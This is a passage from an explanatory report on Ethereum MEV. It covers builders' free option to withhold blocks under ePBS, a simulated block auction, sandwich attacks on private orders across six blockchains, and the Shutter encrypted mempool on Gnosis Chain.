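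In this case the builder would also abandon about 73 percent of its blocks. Withholding is far less common with real blocks, because they contain tips and other income that the builder would lose. If better exchanges or encrypted mempools reduced the other MEV in a block, builders would therefore have less to lose and would withhold more often.

### How often builders would withhold

To estimate how often withholding a block would have been profitable, Mazorra and colleagues examined 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 that contained CEX-DEX arbitrage. They treated each builder and the arbitrageurs in its block as one firm and revalued their trades at Binance prices over the following eight seconds. They counted withholding as profitable if the value of the whole block became negative.

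The contents of one of Titan's blocks were worth 0.058 ETH at the start of the slot. The price of ETH then fell, and after 3.5 seconds the block was losing money. By the end of the eight seconds the loss was 0.064 ETH, which the option would have let Titan avoid.

Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82 percent of the blocks studied, and in up to 6 percent on the most volatile days, when traders most need their transactions to go through. The sample excludes the roughly 40 percent of blocks without such arbitrage, so the average for all blocks would be nearer 0.5 percent. How often withholding would have been profitable depended heavily on where a builder's income came from.

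| Builder | Block value from CEX-DEX arbitrage | Blocks worth withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 15% | 0.66% |
| beaverbuild | 19% | 0.75% |
| rsync, before September 2024 | 29% | 1.09% |
| rsync, from September 2024 | 56% | 3.22% |
| gigabuilder | 85% | 23.44% |

Proposers would have no financial reason to avoid the unreliable builders, since they receive the bid either way.

These estimates are probably too low, because builders who had the option would make larger and riskier trades than those in the historical data. However, some of the price movements on Binance may have come from the arbitrageurs' own trades, which would exaggerate their losses and push the estimates up. Three of the four researchers work at Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost, which ePBS is meant to make unnecessary.

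The eight-second estimate comes from an earlier version of the rules, with a ten-second deadline for blobs, minus two seconds for them to spread. With the present nine-second deadline, the same calculation gives seven. But since December 2025, Ethereum has allowed builders to send most of a blob's data in advance and hold back only a small part. That could cut the spreading time to under half a second, plus the time to reassemble the data, so eight seconds is still a reasonable estimate.

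### Shorter deadlines and penalties

Shortening the option from eight seconds to four would more than halve the number of blocks worth withholding, and shortening it to two would reduce the number by more than 77 percent. But a shorter deadline leaves less time to spread data, so Ethereum would lose much of the extra capacity ePBS is supposed to provide.

The alternative is to fine builders that withhold. Mazorra and colleagues estimate that a fixed fine of 0.075 ETH would prevent about three quarters of cases, and one of 0.5 ETH would prevent 87 percent. They also tested a fine that adjusts itself:

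new fine = old fine + step × (1 − target) after a withheld block

new fine = old fine − step × target after a delivered block

With a target of one withheld block in 1,000, each withheld block raised the fine by about 0.012 ETH, and each delivered block lowered it by a thousandth of that, though never below zero. In the historical data, this reduced the frequency of withheld blocks to 0.096 percent with an average fine of only 0.104 ETH.

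Fines would also hit honest builders whose data arrives late, so builders would need more capital and might charge more to include blobs. If builders could pay proposers more by avoiding fines, proposers would have a reason to sell blocks outside the protocol. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge the free option and mention variable penalties, but EIP-7732 doesn't include them.

### A simulated block market

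In *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examine whether selling blocks by auction makes extraction and inequality worse. They combine a formal model with an agent-based simulation, in which programs act as users, builders and proposers according to fixed rules.

The simulated market had 100 users, 50 builders and 50 proposers. Builders bid in up to 24 rounds, half a second apart. In the main bidding experiment, half the builders attacked users' transactions whenever that was profitable, and the other half only sorted transactions by fee. For comparison, Wang and colleagues simulated a network without builders, where 50 validators took random turns to fill their own blocks. They based transaction fees on Ethereum data and drew attack profits from a distribution fitted to Flashbots' figures. Each run lasted 1,000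 blocks.

One of their examples shows why attackers win auctions. A block has room for three transactions, and the highest fees on offer are 30, 20 and 15 units, so an honest builder's block is worth 65. Another user offers a fee of only 5, but attacking that user's trade would earn 50. An attacker can fill the block with the victim's trade, the attack and the transaction that pays 30. That block is worth 85, so the attacker can outbid the honest builder.

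More generally, let θ be the fraction of candidate blocks that contain an attack, and suppose such a block is ω times as likely to win as one without. The probability that the winning block contains an attack is then

ωθ / (1 + (ω − 1)θ)

If half the candidate blocks contain attacks and those blocks are three times as likely to win as the others, 75 percent of winning blocks contain an attack. If validators are chosen at random, the figure stays at 50 percent.

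The simulations supported this. Attacking builders produced a disproportionate share of blocks, and transactions ended up further from the order in which users created them. The second result measures the amount of reordering, but not how much users lost from it.

Wang and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one participant earns everything. They report as their main finding that ePBS raised it from 0.1749 to 0.8358. But their results section gives 0.8358 for builders' profits and 0.1749 for proposers' revenue, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. Some inequality among proposers is due to luck. If 50 proposers with equal chances of selection share 1,000 blocks, the Gini coefficient for the number of blocks each gets is about 0.12.

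The builders' very unequal profits were also small. The winning bid averaged 95.4 percent of the block's value, so their profits came from the other 4.6 percent.

In a longer simulation of 10,000 blocks, participants could invest their earnings in more validators. An attacking builder that began with 256 ETH initially needed 2,517 blocks to earn another 100 ETH, compared with 2,811 for an attacking validator in the network without builders. The builder grew faster because it earned from both building and proposing blocks.

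### Which findings depend on the assumptions

The study's most important assumption is its baseline, a network without builders. Ethereum's validators already sell most blocks through MEV-Boost's auction, which favours attackers for the same reason. The study is therefore evidence about selling blocks by auction, but it can't show that moving the auction into the protocol would make matters worse.

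Proposers received such a large share because the simulated builders had nearly the same information. Messages reached them at slightly different times, but none had exclusive order flow. The second-best block was therefore almost as valuable as the best, so the winner had to bid nearly the full value of its block. In the real 2024 market, Yang and colleagues found that proposers lost at least 21 percent of block value on the median day. Exclusive deals would survive under ePBS, so 95.4 percent is too optimistic as a forecast.

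The attackers' advantage depends on who carries out the attacks. When only users attack and builders sort transactions by fee, the model predicts the same number of attacks with or without an auction. But searchers on Ethereum pay builders to include their attacks, so a builder that refuses them can't bid as much. On this point, the version of the model where builders attack is closer to reality.

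The findings on long-term growth assume that builders also run validators and reinvest what they earn. The model has no free option, since its builders always deliver.

### Testing and the delayed launch

Developers have included ePBS in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. They test upgrades on practice networks before activating them on mainnet, where transactions involve real money. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development and publishes the upgrade schedule, reported in *Checkpoint #9* (April 2026) that ePBS was proving harder to implement than expected.

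Glamsterdam went live on Sepolia, the first of the two main practice networks, on 6 October. It was due to reach the second, Hoodi, on 26 October, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) announced a postponement four days beforehand. The delay was caused by a part of the upgrade other than proposer-builder separation, which changes the fees for storing data and could break existing programs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reports that a security firm's review found 200 issues, 24 of which require the affected programs to be upgraded or replaced.

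The Ethereum Foundation (2026) confirms that Hoodi is now due to upgrade on 15 December 2026, without any changes to the protocol. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports that mainnet still has no date. The explainer had forecast a launch in the last quarter of 2026, which is now very unlikely. All estimates of how builders would behave under ePBS therefore come from models and historical data, and practice networks can't test them because nobody there has real money at stake.

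### Relays become optional, but builders keep their advantages

Under ePBS, proposers no longer need to trust a relay to get paid, and builders no longer need one to deliver their blocks, which was the main aim. In the proposal's discussion thread, *EIP-7732*, someone asked whether the design would just move MEV-Boost's market structure into the protocol. A supporter replied that the flaw they wanted to fix was the forced reliance on a trusted party.

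Relays may survive as an option. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem* recommends making ePBS the network's highest priority, but the essay concedes that no design can fully remove the incentive to use relays. EIP-7732 also lets builders promise payment by other means, though proposers would have to trust them to pay. The network's public channel for bids doesn't carry such offers, so builders and proposers would need a private one.

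Builders would still read every order they receive and choose the sequence. A builder with an exclusive bundle could still win with a bid far below the block's value. The protocol would guarantee that the proposer receives the bid but do nothing to raise it. Searchers would still prefer builders that win often. New builders would face the added cost of a deposit, which *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam*, by the software developer Sigma Prime, criticizes as a further obstacle in an already concentrated market. The 1 ETH minimum is small, but a builder has to keep enough on deposit to cover its largest bids.

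Large validators might even gain an advantage. A proposer who sees a high bid can delay the block in the hope of a higher bid, and builders who expect this will start with lower bids.

Solo validators would lose most from this, according to the modelling study *From PBS to ePBS* (2026). A large staking company sells blocks repeatedly, so it can earn a reputation for not holding out, while builders deal with a solo validator once and know nothing about it. Solo validators might remedy this by running software in a trusted execution environment that binds them to a selling policy announced in advance, but proposers and builders would then have to trust the hardware.

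EIP-7732 does not hide users' orders from builders, but some proposals to encrypt Ethereum's mempool would build on its rule that builders commit to a block before delivering its contents.

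## Private transaction channels and the attacks that still reach them

Most traders on Ethereum now send their orders to builders through private channels instead of the public mempool, so sandwich attackers are not supposed to see them. This works only if everyone who handles an order keeps it secret, and a three-year study of six blockchains shows that some orders still leak.

### From the public mempool to private channels

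Private channels began as a service for searchers. In January 2021 Flashbots launched a relay that carried searchers' bundles to miners, and by April mining pools with more than 84 percent of Ethereum's computing power had adopted its system, according to Flashbots. In October 2021 the company launched Flashbots Protect, a private channel for ordinary users. A wallet sends transactions to the server address in its settings, so a user can switch to a private channel by changing that address. Wallets and trading apps can also make this change for their users.

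*No Place to Hide*, a 2026 study by Heimbach and colleagues, found that the share of Ethereum swaps appearing in the public mempool fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to under 20 percent by mid-2026. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum, puts the private share at 85 percent of trades and 95 percent of trading volume.

Some users switch to private channels after an attack. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich in the public mempool, and 37 percent adopted a private channel within 60 days. After a seventh attack, the figure was over 54 percent. Users who switched had lost barely more than those who didn't. But the private share of all transactions was also rising, from 32 percent in November 2024 to 50 percent in February 2025, so some of these users would have switched without being attacked.

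A private channel requires trust in the builder, who still receives orders in readable form. CoW DAO acknowledges in its documentation for MEV Blocker, a private channel it helped develop, that builders could in theory misuse what they see even with the "full privacy" setting, though it argues that doing so isn't in their interest. Encryption would hide orders mathematically, without relying on the builder's interests.

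### What order-flow auctions reveal

An order that stays completely secret earns no refund. In the example from the background section, the buyer's purchase left a back-runner 2,727 USDC in profit. An order-flow auction gives searchers enough information to find that opportunity and makes them bid for it. MEV Blocker has builders return 90 percent of the winning bid, so if the winner bid 90 percent of the profit, or 2,454 USDC, the buyer would get back 2,209 USDC.

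The same information helps an attacker, who also needs to know that a purchase is coming and which pool it will use. Ethereum's main auctions limit this risk in different ways.

| Service | Who can see orders | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| MEV-Share | Any searcher | By default, the pool and the fact that someone is trading |
| MEV Blocker | Any searcher, or a selected group | Swaps without the signature or slippage limit, mixed with fake transactions |
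| Blink | Approved searchers | The full transaction |

Flashbots' MEV-Share lets users choose how much to reveal about their transactions. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* explains that revealing more can increase the refund, while revealing only the transaction's identifying code will very likely reduce it. Limited hints can still be informative. In *How Informative Are MEV-Share Hints?*, Subbu linked 54.6 percent of 6,843 hints to exchange trades after decoding them, but only 0.9 percent on a simple reading.

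MEV Blocker relies on keeping attackers uncertain. In the worked example, a limit of 9 ETH held the attacker's first purchase to about 1,583 USDC. An attacker who can't see the limit has to guess it, and buying too much makes the buyer's trade fail. The fake transactions add the risk of buying ahead of a trade that doesn't exist. According to MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction*, the service also hides orders from searchers if they are unlikely to attract a back-run.

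Blink depends on vetting its searchers. According to its *State Update Auction*, Blink forwards each transaction to builders immediately while it runs the auction, so users don't wait for bids.

### Six blockchains over three years

Heimbach and colleagues searched for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected orders from July 2023 to June 2026. The six blockchains they studied protect orders in different ways.

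| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks | Bots | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Orders go only to upcoming validators | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Orders are public but execute in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private channels to builders | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | Only the network's operator sees orders | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | Only the network's operator sees orders | 0 | 0 | – |
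| Monad | Orders go only to upcoming validators | 0 | 0 | – |

Monad launched only in November 2025, so its zero covers about seven months.

Attackers who can't control the order of transactions in a block rarely trade right next to their victims, so the researchers looked for a looser pattern. On every chain except Solana, where the rules differed slightly, a bot had to buy a token and sell the same amount, to within 1 percent, back to the same pool no more than five blocks later. Another trader had to buy the token in between. To avoid double counting, a transaction that was part of one attack could not be the victim of another. The researchers then applied the tests described in the background section, which remove traders who produce the pattern by accident.

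For Ethereum, they also had to identify which victims were private, so they looked for the transactions in archives of the public mempool. They excluded transactions missing from the archives if the records for that hour were poor. They counted a bot only if every victim was private in at least two thirds of its sandwiches, which reduced the number of bots from 31 to seven. The Ethereum figure therefore covers bots that specialize in attacking private orders and omits private victims of bots that mainly attack the public mempool.

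### Seven bots, one operator, and the case against blaming builders

All seven Ethereum bots appear to belong to one operator. Six ran one after another, each replacing the last within a week. The bots share much of their code, and their deployment and funding records trace to the same account.

This operator seems to have known that orders were coming without knowing exactly where they would land. In the public mempool, an attacker's two trades usually sit directly on either side of the victim's. Here the first trade came a median of 58 transactions before the victim's and the second a median of 131 after, and more than 40 percent of attacks spanned more than one block. About 92 percent of all the attacks made a profit before fees, compared with 99 percent in the public mempool. In nearly all the failures, someone else had traded in the same pool between the attacker's two trades.

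Builders are suspects because they can read private orders. A builder that attacked orders in its own blocks could place its trades right beside the victim's, and its blocks would contain more than their share of attacks. The researchers compared each builder's share of attacks with its share of blocks from November 2025 to April 2026. Titan, which built 47.7 percent of blocks, had 1.13 to 1.24 times as many attacks as its block share implied. Other builders' ratios varied around one.

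This is good evidence that no large builder was carrying out the attacks in its own blocks. It is weaker evidence against a leak, since a builder could pass orders to an attacker who sends trades to every builder, which would spread the attacks across everyone's blocks.

### Auctions and discarded blocks as sources of leaks

Order-flow auctions are a more likely source. Of 39,461 victims, 62.7 percent appear in the records of at least one auction. Heimbach and colleagues propose two explanations:

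- Combining feeds: a searcher who watches both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker can compare them to separate real orders from fake ones. Some 5,280 victims appear in the records of these two services and no others.
- Misusing access: Blink's approved searchers receive everything an attacker needs to know. Another 8,259 victims appear only in Blink's records.

In both groups, nearly nine in ten victims were the only victim in their sandwich attack, so the attacker was probably targeting them.

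These matches show that searchers could have seen the orders, but not that the attacker obtained them that way. The 62.7 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many private swaps go through auctions in general. The records are also incomplete, because those for Blink begin in August 2025 and include only orders that reached BuilderNet. Flashbots, which runs an auction that competes with Blink, supplied them, and one of the four researchers works there.

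Many victims had little chance of a refund. A back-runner usually needs a second pool to trade the same tokens, but 68 percent of victims used the only active pool for their pair. The researchers tested 31,259 cases and found a direct back-run that was profitable after transaction costs in only 484. They ruled out any profitable back-run in 62 percent of cases and couldn't settle many of the rest. They recommend that auctions withhold orders for tokens with no alternative pool, since revealing them puts users at risk without benefiting them.

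Private orders can also leak when the network discards a block, usually because it arrived late. The block's transactions are already public, and they have to wait for another block. The researchers found 56,730 private swaps in discarded blocks, and bots later sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about 5 percent.

When attackers competed for an exposed order, they paid most of the gross profit in fees to the network and its block producers, and none of it went to the victims. Some of these orders reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots could see them. For attacks on those orders, fees were 76 percent of the gross profit, and the median attack netted one cent. When an order was visible only in the discarded block, fees were 11 percent and the median attack netted $37.

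### First-come-first-served ordering on Tron

Tron doesn't hide pending transactions. Its block producers are supposed to execute transactions in the order they arrive, so an attacker can't pay to go ahead of a victim but can still get ahead by being faster. Heimbach and colleagues think the bots do this by monitoring the mempool and racing each victim's transaction to the block producer. They couldn't observe the races directly, but the attacks were spread fairly evenly across block producers, which makes it unlikely that particular producers were breaking the rule.

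Tron says its ordering rule stops about 98 percent of front-running and that the remaining attempts mostly fail. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because the bots profited from 74 to 96 percent of their sandwiches. But those rates leave out bots that lost the race to trade first, because a bot that trades after the victim doesn't form a sandwich. The study therefore shows that thousands of attacks succeeded, but not how many the rule stopped.

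The rule changes what attackers compete on. They spent 29 percent of their gross profit on fees on Tron and 59 percent on Ethereum. They may spend part of the rest on faster connections, as traders do on stock exchanges, but the blockchain doesn't record that spending.

### Base and Arbitrum

On Base, one bot made 202 attacks in August 2023, when a software fault was exposing pending transactions. The other three bots probably relied mostly on predictable victims. In one case, three wallets made nearly identical purchases about every two minutes. A bot could therefore buy ahead of them without seeing any order, which neither private channels nor encryption can prevent.

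The absence of attacks on Arbitrum may not last, because conditions there are changing. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that Arbitrum voted in September 2026 to replace Timeboost, its auction for a head start. Traders will instead bid for position in 125-millisecond rounds. Blink also now broadcasts pending Arbitrum transactions to connected searchers, so the operator is no longer the only party that can see those orders.

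### Why Solana has so many attacks

Part of the gap between Solana and Ethereum comes from how the study counts protected orders. It includes all orders on Solana, which has no public mempool, but only private orders on Ethereum. Adding the 1.79 million attacks found in Ethereum's public mempool brings Ethereum's total to about 1.8 million, still far below Solana's 28 million.

Lower costs help explain the rest. Fees averaged about $12 per attack on Ethereum and $1.36 on Solana. The typical attack on Solana grossed about $3, so it would have lost money at Ethereum's average fee. But part of the Ethereum fee is a bid that rises with the expected profit, so small attacks there may cost less than the average.

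Solana has no mempool, but until March 2024 the infrastructure company Jito held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds on their way to participating validators and showed them to searchers. Jito closed this feed because of the harm to users, and several organizations later withdrew funds from validators they suspected of helping attackers. The table shows how attacks changed after each step. The third column gives the share of attacks in blocks from validators that had at least 1.5 times as many attacks as expected.

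| Period begins | Attacks per day | In high-attack validators' blocks | Spanning several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Jito's feed is open | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2024: Jito closes the feed | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024: Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| February 2025: Marinade, a staking pool, blocks validators | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
| October 2025: Jito's staking pool removes validators | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

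Attacks rose steeply during the period in the first row, reaching 125,000 a day just before the feed closed, which the average doesn't show. They then fell sharply but soon increased again through other routes. In the last period there were still about 20,000 attacks a day, but they no longer clustered around particular validators.

Victims were by then concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. Since the second quarter of 2025, Axiom's users have made up more than 37 percent of victims. Axiom's share of victims was 14 to 21 times its share of swaps, or roughly half that when counting only sandwiches with a single victim. Trading apps handle many obscure tokens, whose small pools make sandwich attacks more profitable, so the app itself may not be the source of the leaks.

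Axiom had put a protective flag on 98.5 percent of the transactions in which its users were attacked. The flag stops front-running only inside bundles sent through Jito, and just 16.5 percent of the attacks on flagged transactions included a payment to Jito.

Validators may also still be a source of leaks. In September 2026, Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs alleged that some were taking at least 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month to leak incoming trades (Wise, 2026, *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*). Vacariu traced the payments to a data feed that the staking company Everstake sells for $4,000 a month. Everstake said it uses filters to prevent front-running and sandwich attacks and doesn't encourage either.

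### Current losses in the public mempool

Figures for public sandwich attacks need to be corrected for errors before they can serve as a comparison. "When Frontrunning is Alchemy" examined a dashboard covering 30 days around March 2026, which showed bots making $4.749 million after $1.404 million in costs. Three of the listed attacks accounted for $4.70 million of the profit, and all three were data errors. In one, the dashboard mishandled a token that charges a 90 percent fee on every trade, so a user who had swapped $1.44 appeared to have lost $1.79 million.

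Correcting these errors lowers the average loss per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22. It also lowers users' implied total loss over the 30 days from the dashboard's $6 million to about $1.4 million. Bots kept only about $50,000 after costs. About 97 percent of their gross profit went on fees, which the network destroyed or passed to builders and proposers.

The operator that specialized in private orders made 2,581 attacks in March 2026. Its main bot averaged about $16 in gross profit per attack, so its total was probably about $41,000. Attacks on public orders therefore cost traders over 30 times as much, even though only 5 percent of trading volume was public.

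If all the dashboard's victims used the public mempool, their losses were about 7 basis points of public trading volume. Losses on private trades were about a hundredth of a basis point of private volume. On a 30,000 USDC trade, the average loss is about $22 in public and 3 cents in private.

These figures exaggerate the benefit of switching. Private volume includes many trades by searchers and professional firms, which are hard to attack, and the private estimate covers only the specialist operator. Mancino and Rezzoli found many more private attacks, 2,932 in November and December 2024, with losses of $409,236. Heimbach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to gaps in the mempool archive that made public transactions look private. But even Mancino and Rezzoli counted 40 public attacks for every private one. Private channels almost certainly reduce an individual trader's risk.

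It is less certain whether private channels have reduced total losses. Heimbach and colleagues found a steep fall in public attacks from late 2024. However, the dashboard's averages imply about 2,000 attacks a day around March 2026, close to the 1,900 a day that Mancino and Rezzoli counted in late 2024. The methods differ, so the similarity doesn't prove that attacks held steady. Attacks may not fall in proportion to public orders if the users who still submit orders publicly are the easiest to exploit.

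### Refunds and payments for orders

Private channels can also pay traders refunds, in addition to changing their sandwich losses. By January 2026, MEV Blocker had returned more than 6,100 ETH and served over 4.5 million users, according to bitbank's Japanese news item *ブロックチェーン企業Consensys、MEV Blockerを買収*. At $3,000 per ETH, that is $18 million, or about $4 per user, and roughly 30 times the gross profit of the seven Ethereum bots over the three years. The size of each refund depends on the searcher's bid, which can be well below the profit from the back-run.

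Private channels also supply the exclusive order flow that builders' profits depend on. Builders pay MEV Blocker for its orders, and MEV Blocker passes 90 percent of those fees to the wallets and apps that sent the orders. So a wallet may earn more from a channel that isn't the safest for its users. Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, has owned MEV Blocker since January, when its SMG division bought the service (SMG, 2026).

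Full encryption would stop searchers from reading orders but make refunds harder to provide, because searchers couldn't see which orders to back-run. Flashbots' *Encrypted backruns* describes prototypes that let searchers prepare a back-run while the user's transaction stays encrypted. The prototypes are still slower than trusted hardware and rely on an honest builder to do the decrypting.

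## Shutter on Gnosis Chain: an encrypted mempool in use

Threshold encryption spreads the trust that a private channel requires across a committee, because nobody can read an order until a set number of members cooperate. The software company brainbot develops one such system, Shutter, which went live on Gnosis Chain in July 2024. Gnosis Chain is a smaller blockchain that copies much of Ethereum's design but has its own validators. Few people used Shutter, and by September 2026 Gnosis no longer considered it part of the chain.

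### Splitting a secret into shares

Suppose three people are to guard the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it but nobody can do so alone. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the number in a formula such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The 3 is a random choice. The three people receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. (The second is 13 before taking the remainder.)

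The secret is the value at x = 0, and two shares are enough to find it because two points determine a straight line. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from x = 1 therefore gives 10 − 3 = 7. The same calculation fits on one line:

2 · f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11)

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The person with the 10 can't rule out any secret from 0 to 10, because each possible secret has a slope that gives 10 at x = 1. Requiring four shares instead of two means adding two random terms to the formula, one in x² and one in x³.

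### A key that opens one transaction

If committee members pooled their shares to decrypt one transaction, they would learn the secret and could read every later transaction too. Dziembowski, Faust and Luhn describe how to avoid this in *Shutter Network*. Each transaction or batch gets a label, and a public formula turns the label into a point H on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The decryption key for that label is s · H, where s is the secret.

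Members never reveal their shares. Each publishes only the share multiplied by H. In the example, on a small curve where multiples repeat after 11 steps, the first two members publish 10H and 2H, and anyone can combine them:

2 · (10H) − 2H = 18H = 7H

This key opens only transactions with its own label. Working back from 7H to 7 would be easy here, with only 11 possibilities, but it is practically impossible on the curves that real systems use.

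Users can encrypt without contacting the committee. The committee publishes s · P once, where P is a fixed point. The sender picks a random number r, attaches r · P to the message and scrambles the message with a value that can be computed in two ways:

e(H, s · P)^r = e(s · H, r · P)

Here e is a pairing, a function that combines two points into a number-like value. The sender computes the left side. Once the committee releases s · H, anyone can compute the right side and decrypt.

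No member ever knows s. Each member picks a random number and deals out shares of it, and s is the sum of all these numbers. Each member adds up the shares it receives to get its own share of s.

Dziembowski and colleagues acknowledge a serious mistake in an early version of Shutter's code. The value r should have depended on the transaction's content, so that decryption would expose any tampering, but the code computed r without that content. An attacker could have altered a hidden transaction without reading it. Outside researchers found the error and reported it to the developers.

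### The path of a transaction

Shutter calls its committee members keypers. A February 2024 post by Shutter Network describes how they work with Gnosis Chain's validators:

1. The user sends a transaction to Shutter's server, which encrypts it. Users can also encrypt it themselves if they have the software.
2. The server passes the encrypted transaction to the sequencing contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps a public queue.
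3. When it is the turn of a validator who has signed up for Shutter, the keypers take transactions from the front of the queue, up to a size limit. Each keyper publishes its share of the key for each transaction.
4. Once enough shares are public, the validator computes the keys and decrypts the transactions.
5. The validator puts them at the top of the block in the order of the queue. Ordinary transactions come after them.

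If the keys arrive too late, the validator produces an ordinary block, according to the meeting notes *Core Devs Call* (dapplion, 0xarmagan and filoozom, 2024). The chain therefore keeps running when the keypers fail, but encrypted transactions have to wait.

If the buyer from the background section sends the 30,000 USDC purchase through Shutter, they get 9.09 ETH instead of the 8.28 ETH they would get after a sandwich attack, provided everyone follows the rules and the pool's price hasn't moved. But a back-runner can collect the 2,727 USDC of arbitrage profit in the same block, and Shutter, unlike an order-flow auction, returns none of it to the buyer. *The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum*, by Lührs, Bezzenberger and colleagues, treats back-running as acceptable and leaves open how to share its profits.

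### Delays and failures

*Shutterized Optimism*, an undated report on Shutter's forum, measured how long keys took to arrive on Gnosis Chain. Most took just over one second and nearly all took less than three. Most of the delay comes from sending messages, first the shares and then the combined key. The cryptography adds little, since a keyper needs less than two milliseconds to produce a share.

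For users, the wait for a participating validator mattered more. The table shows the main published figures. The later ones come from brainbot's monthly updates (2025, 2026), and the most recent from *Shutter Network*, EthSystems' profile of the system.

| Date | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | About 5% of validators take part, with one such block every 3 minutes or so | dapplion and colleagues |
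| 7 August 2024 | In a long test, 90% of transactions enter a block immediately | dapplion and colleagues |
| 23 October 2024 | 24 failures in over 8,000 on Chiado, a practice network | dapplion and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 5 of 7 keypers active | brainbot |
| February 2026 | 100% inclusion on Chiado and Gnosis Chain, 6 of 7 keypers active | brainbot |
| July 2026 | 6 of 7 keypers active | brainbot |
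| September 2026 | 6 of 7 keypers online | EthSystems |

The figures in the first row are not quite consistent. Gnosis Chain adds a block every five seconds, so 5 percent of validators should produce one about every 100 seconds. Some participating validators were missing their blocks at the time, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Because the network picks validators at random, an average gap of three minutes between such blocks means an average wait of three minutes, no matter how recently the last one appeared. About one transaction in 28 would wait more than ten minutes. If the price of ETH moves by 5 percent in a typical day, it moves by about 0.2 percent in three minutes, or about 70 USDC on the example purchase. The movement can help or hurt the buyer, but it makes the price less certain.

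Reliability later improved, though the 100 percent figure was reported without the number of transactions it covers. The tests may also have put little load on the system. In the same month, brainbot found a fault in Erigon, one of the programs validators run, that effectively limited users to one encrypted transaction per block.

Shutter Network had planned for a committee of 21 keypers, but the system launched with seven and still had seven in 2026. Any four could decrypt, so the system could tolerate three absences. In August 2025, five were active, so two more failures would have stopped it.

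A larger committee might not prevent every outage. *Shutterized Optimism* estimates that larger committees would miss a two-second deadline about once in 100,000 times, assuming that keypers fail independently. But on the night of 30 July 2024, all of Gnosis Chain's keypers stopped sending keys at the same time. They resumed the next morning, after someone restarted one of the computers that help them find each other.

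### Where users still depend on trust

Shutter's server receives transactions unencrypted, so its operator could exploit or leak them, as with a private channel. Shutter Network acknowledged the risk in February 2024 and planned software to encrypt transactions on the user's device. Lührs and colleagues also argue that encryption should happen there. In October 2026, EthSystems still listed trust in the server among the system's risks.

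Validators can also read transactions before fixing their order. Gnosis (2024) said in its launch announcement that validators couldn't see a transaction's details until it was in a block. But in the procedure Shutter Network describes, the validator decrypts the transactions before building the block. *An Anti-Collusion Mechanism for Threshold Encrypted Mempools* explains that a proposer can wait for decryption and then reorder transactions unless their positions are already fixed.

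A dishonest validator could therefore decrypt the example purchase and sandwich it for the same 2,912 USDC as in the original attack. Anyone could detect this by comparing the block with the public queue, but the validator would lose no deposit. Deliberately leaving the purchase out would be harder to prove, because the validator could claim that the decryption keys arrived late.

The original plan, discussed by developers in *Shutterized Beacon Chain*, was to begin with voluntary promises and add penalties later, but Gnosis Chain never got them. A later Shutter design for Ethereum, *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations*, has builders commit before the keypers release any keys and penalizes builders who break the commitment.

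Some transactions lose their protection by accident. If the keypers release a transaction's key but the transaction doesn't make it into a block, anyone can read it. An automatic service then resends it through the public mempool, where bots can attack it. Gnosis' *Welcome to the Future* (2024) describes such cases as rare. In the August 2024 test, one transaction in ten was not included immediately, although the keys for some of those may not have been released.

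Using a separate key for each transaction limits the damage, because transactions further back in the queue stay encrypted. A single key for a whole period would make every transaction left over from that period readable. But with separate keys, keypers must exchange more messages as traffic grows.

The keypers are a further risk, because four of them could secretly combine their shares and read the whole queue. Even without their help, an observer can see roughly how long an encrypted transaction is and how much computation it may use.

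### Adoption and withdrawal

On a funding page, Shutter reported a total of over 4,000 encrypted transactions. The page is undated but mentions a proposal from February 2025. If the count dates from March 2025, about eight months after the launch, users had sent an average of about 17 a day. Gnosis Chain adds 17,280 blocks a day, so even if each block had held only one transaction, about one in 1,000 would have gone through Shutter. Neither Shutter nor Gnosis appears to have published the actual share.

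Figures for validators are also scarce. Gnosis Chain had 300,000 validators in October 2024, so 5 percent would have been about 15,000. Lührs and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that "a substantial percentage" were taking part, but didn't say how many. In April 2026, brainbot (2026) considered the system ready for wider adoption and was still seeking support from Gnosis, the software company Nethermind and the validators.

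Participation was voluntary for both users and validators, which probably kept it low. Users had to add Shutter's server to their wallets and wait longer for their transactions. Validators had little to gain in fees by joining because there were so few encrypted transactions, and the waits would stay long unless more validators joined. Shutter Network had warned before the launch that a voluntary system might have this problem, and planned to eventually make participation compulsory for validators.

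Gnosis archived its Shutter documentation in September 2026 and said Shutter was no longer part of the chain, according to EthSystems. That month, brainbot still reported an active set of keypers.

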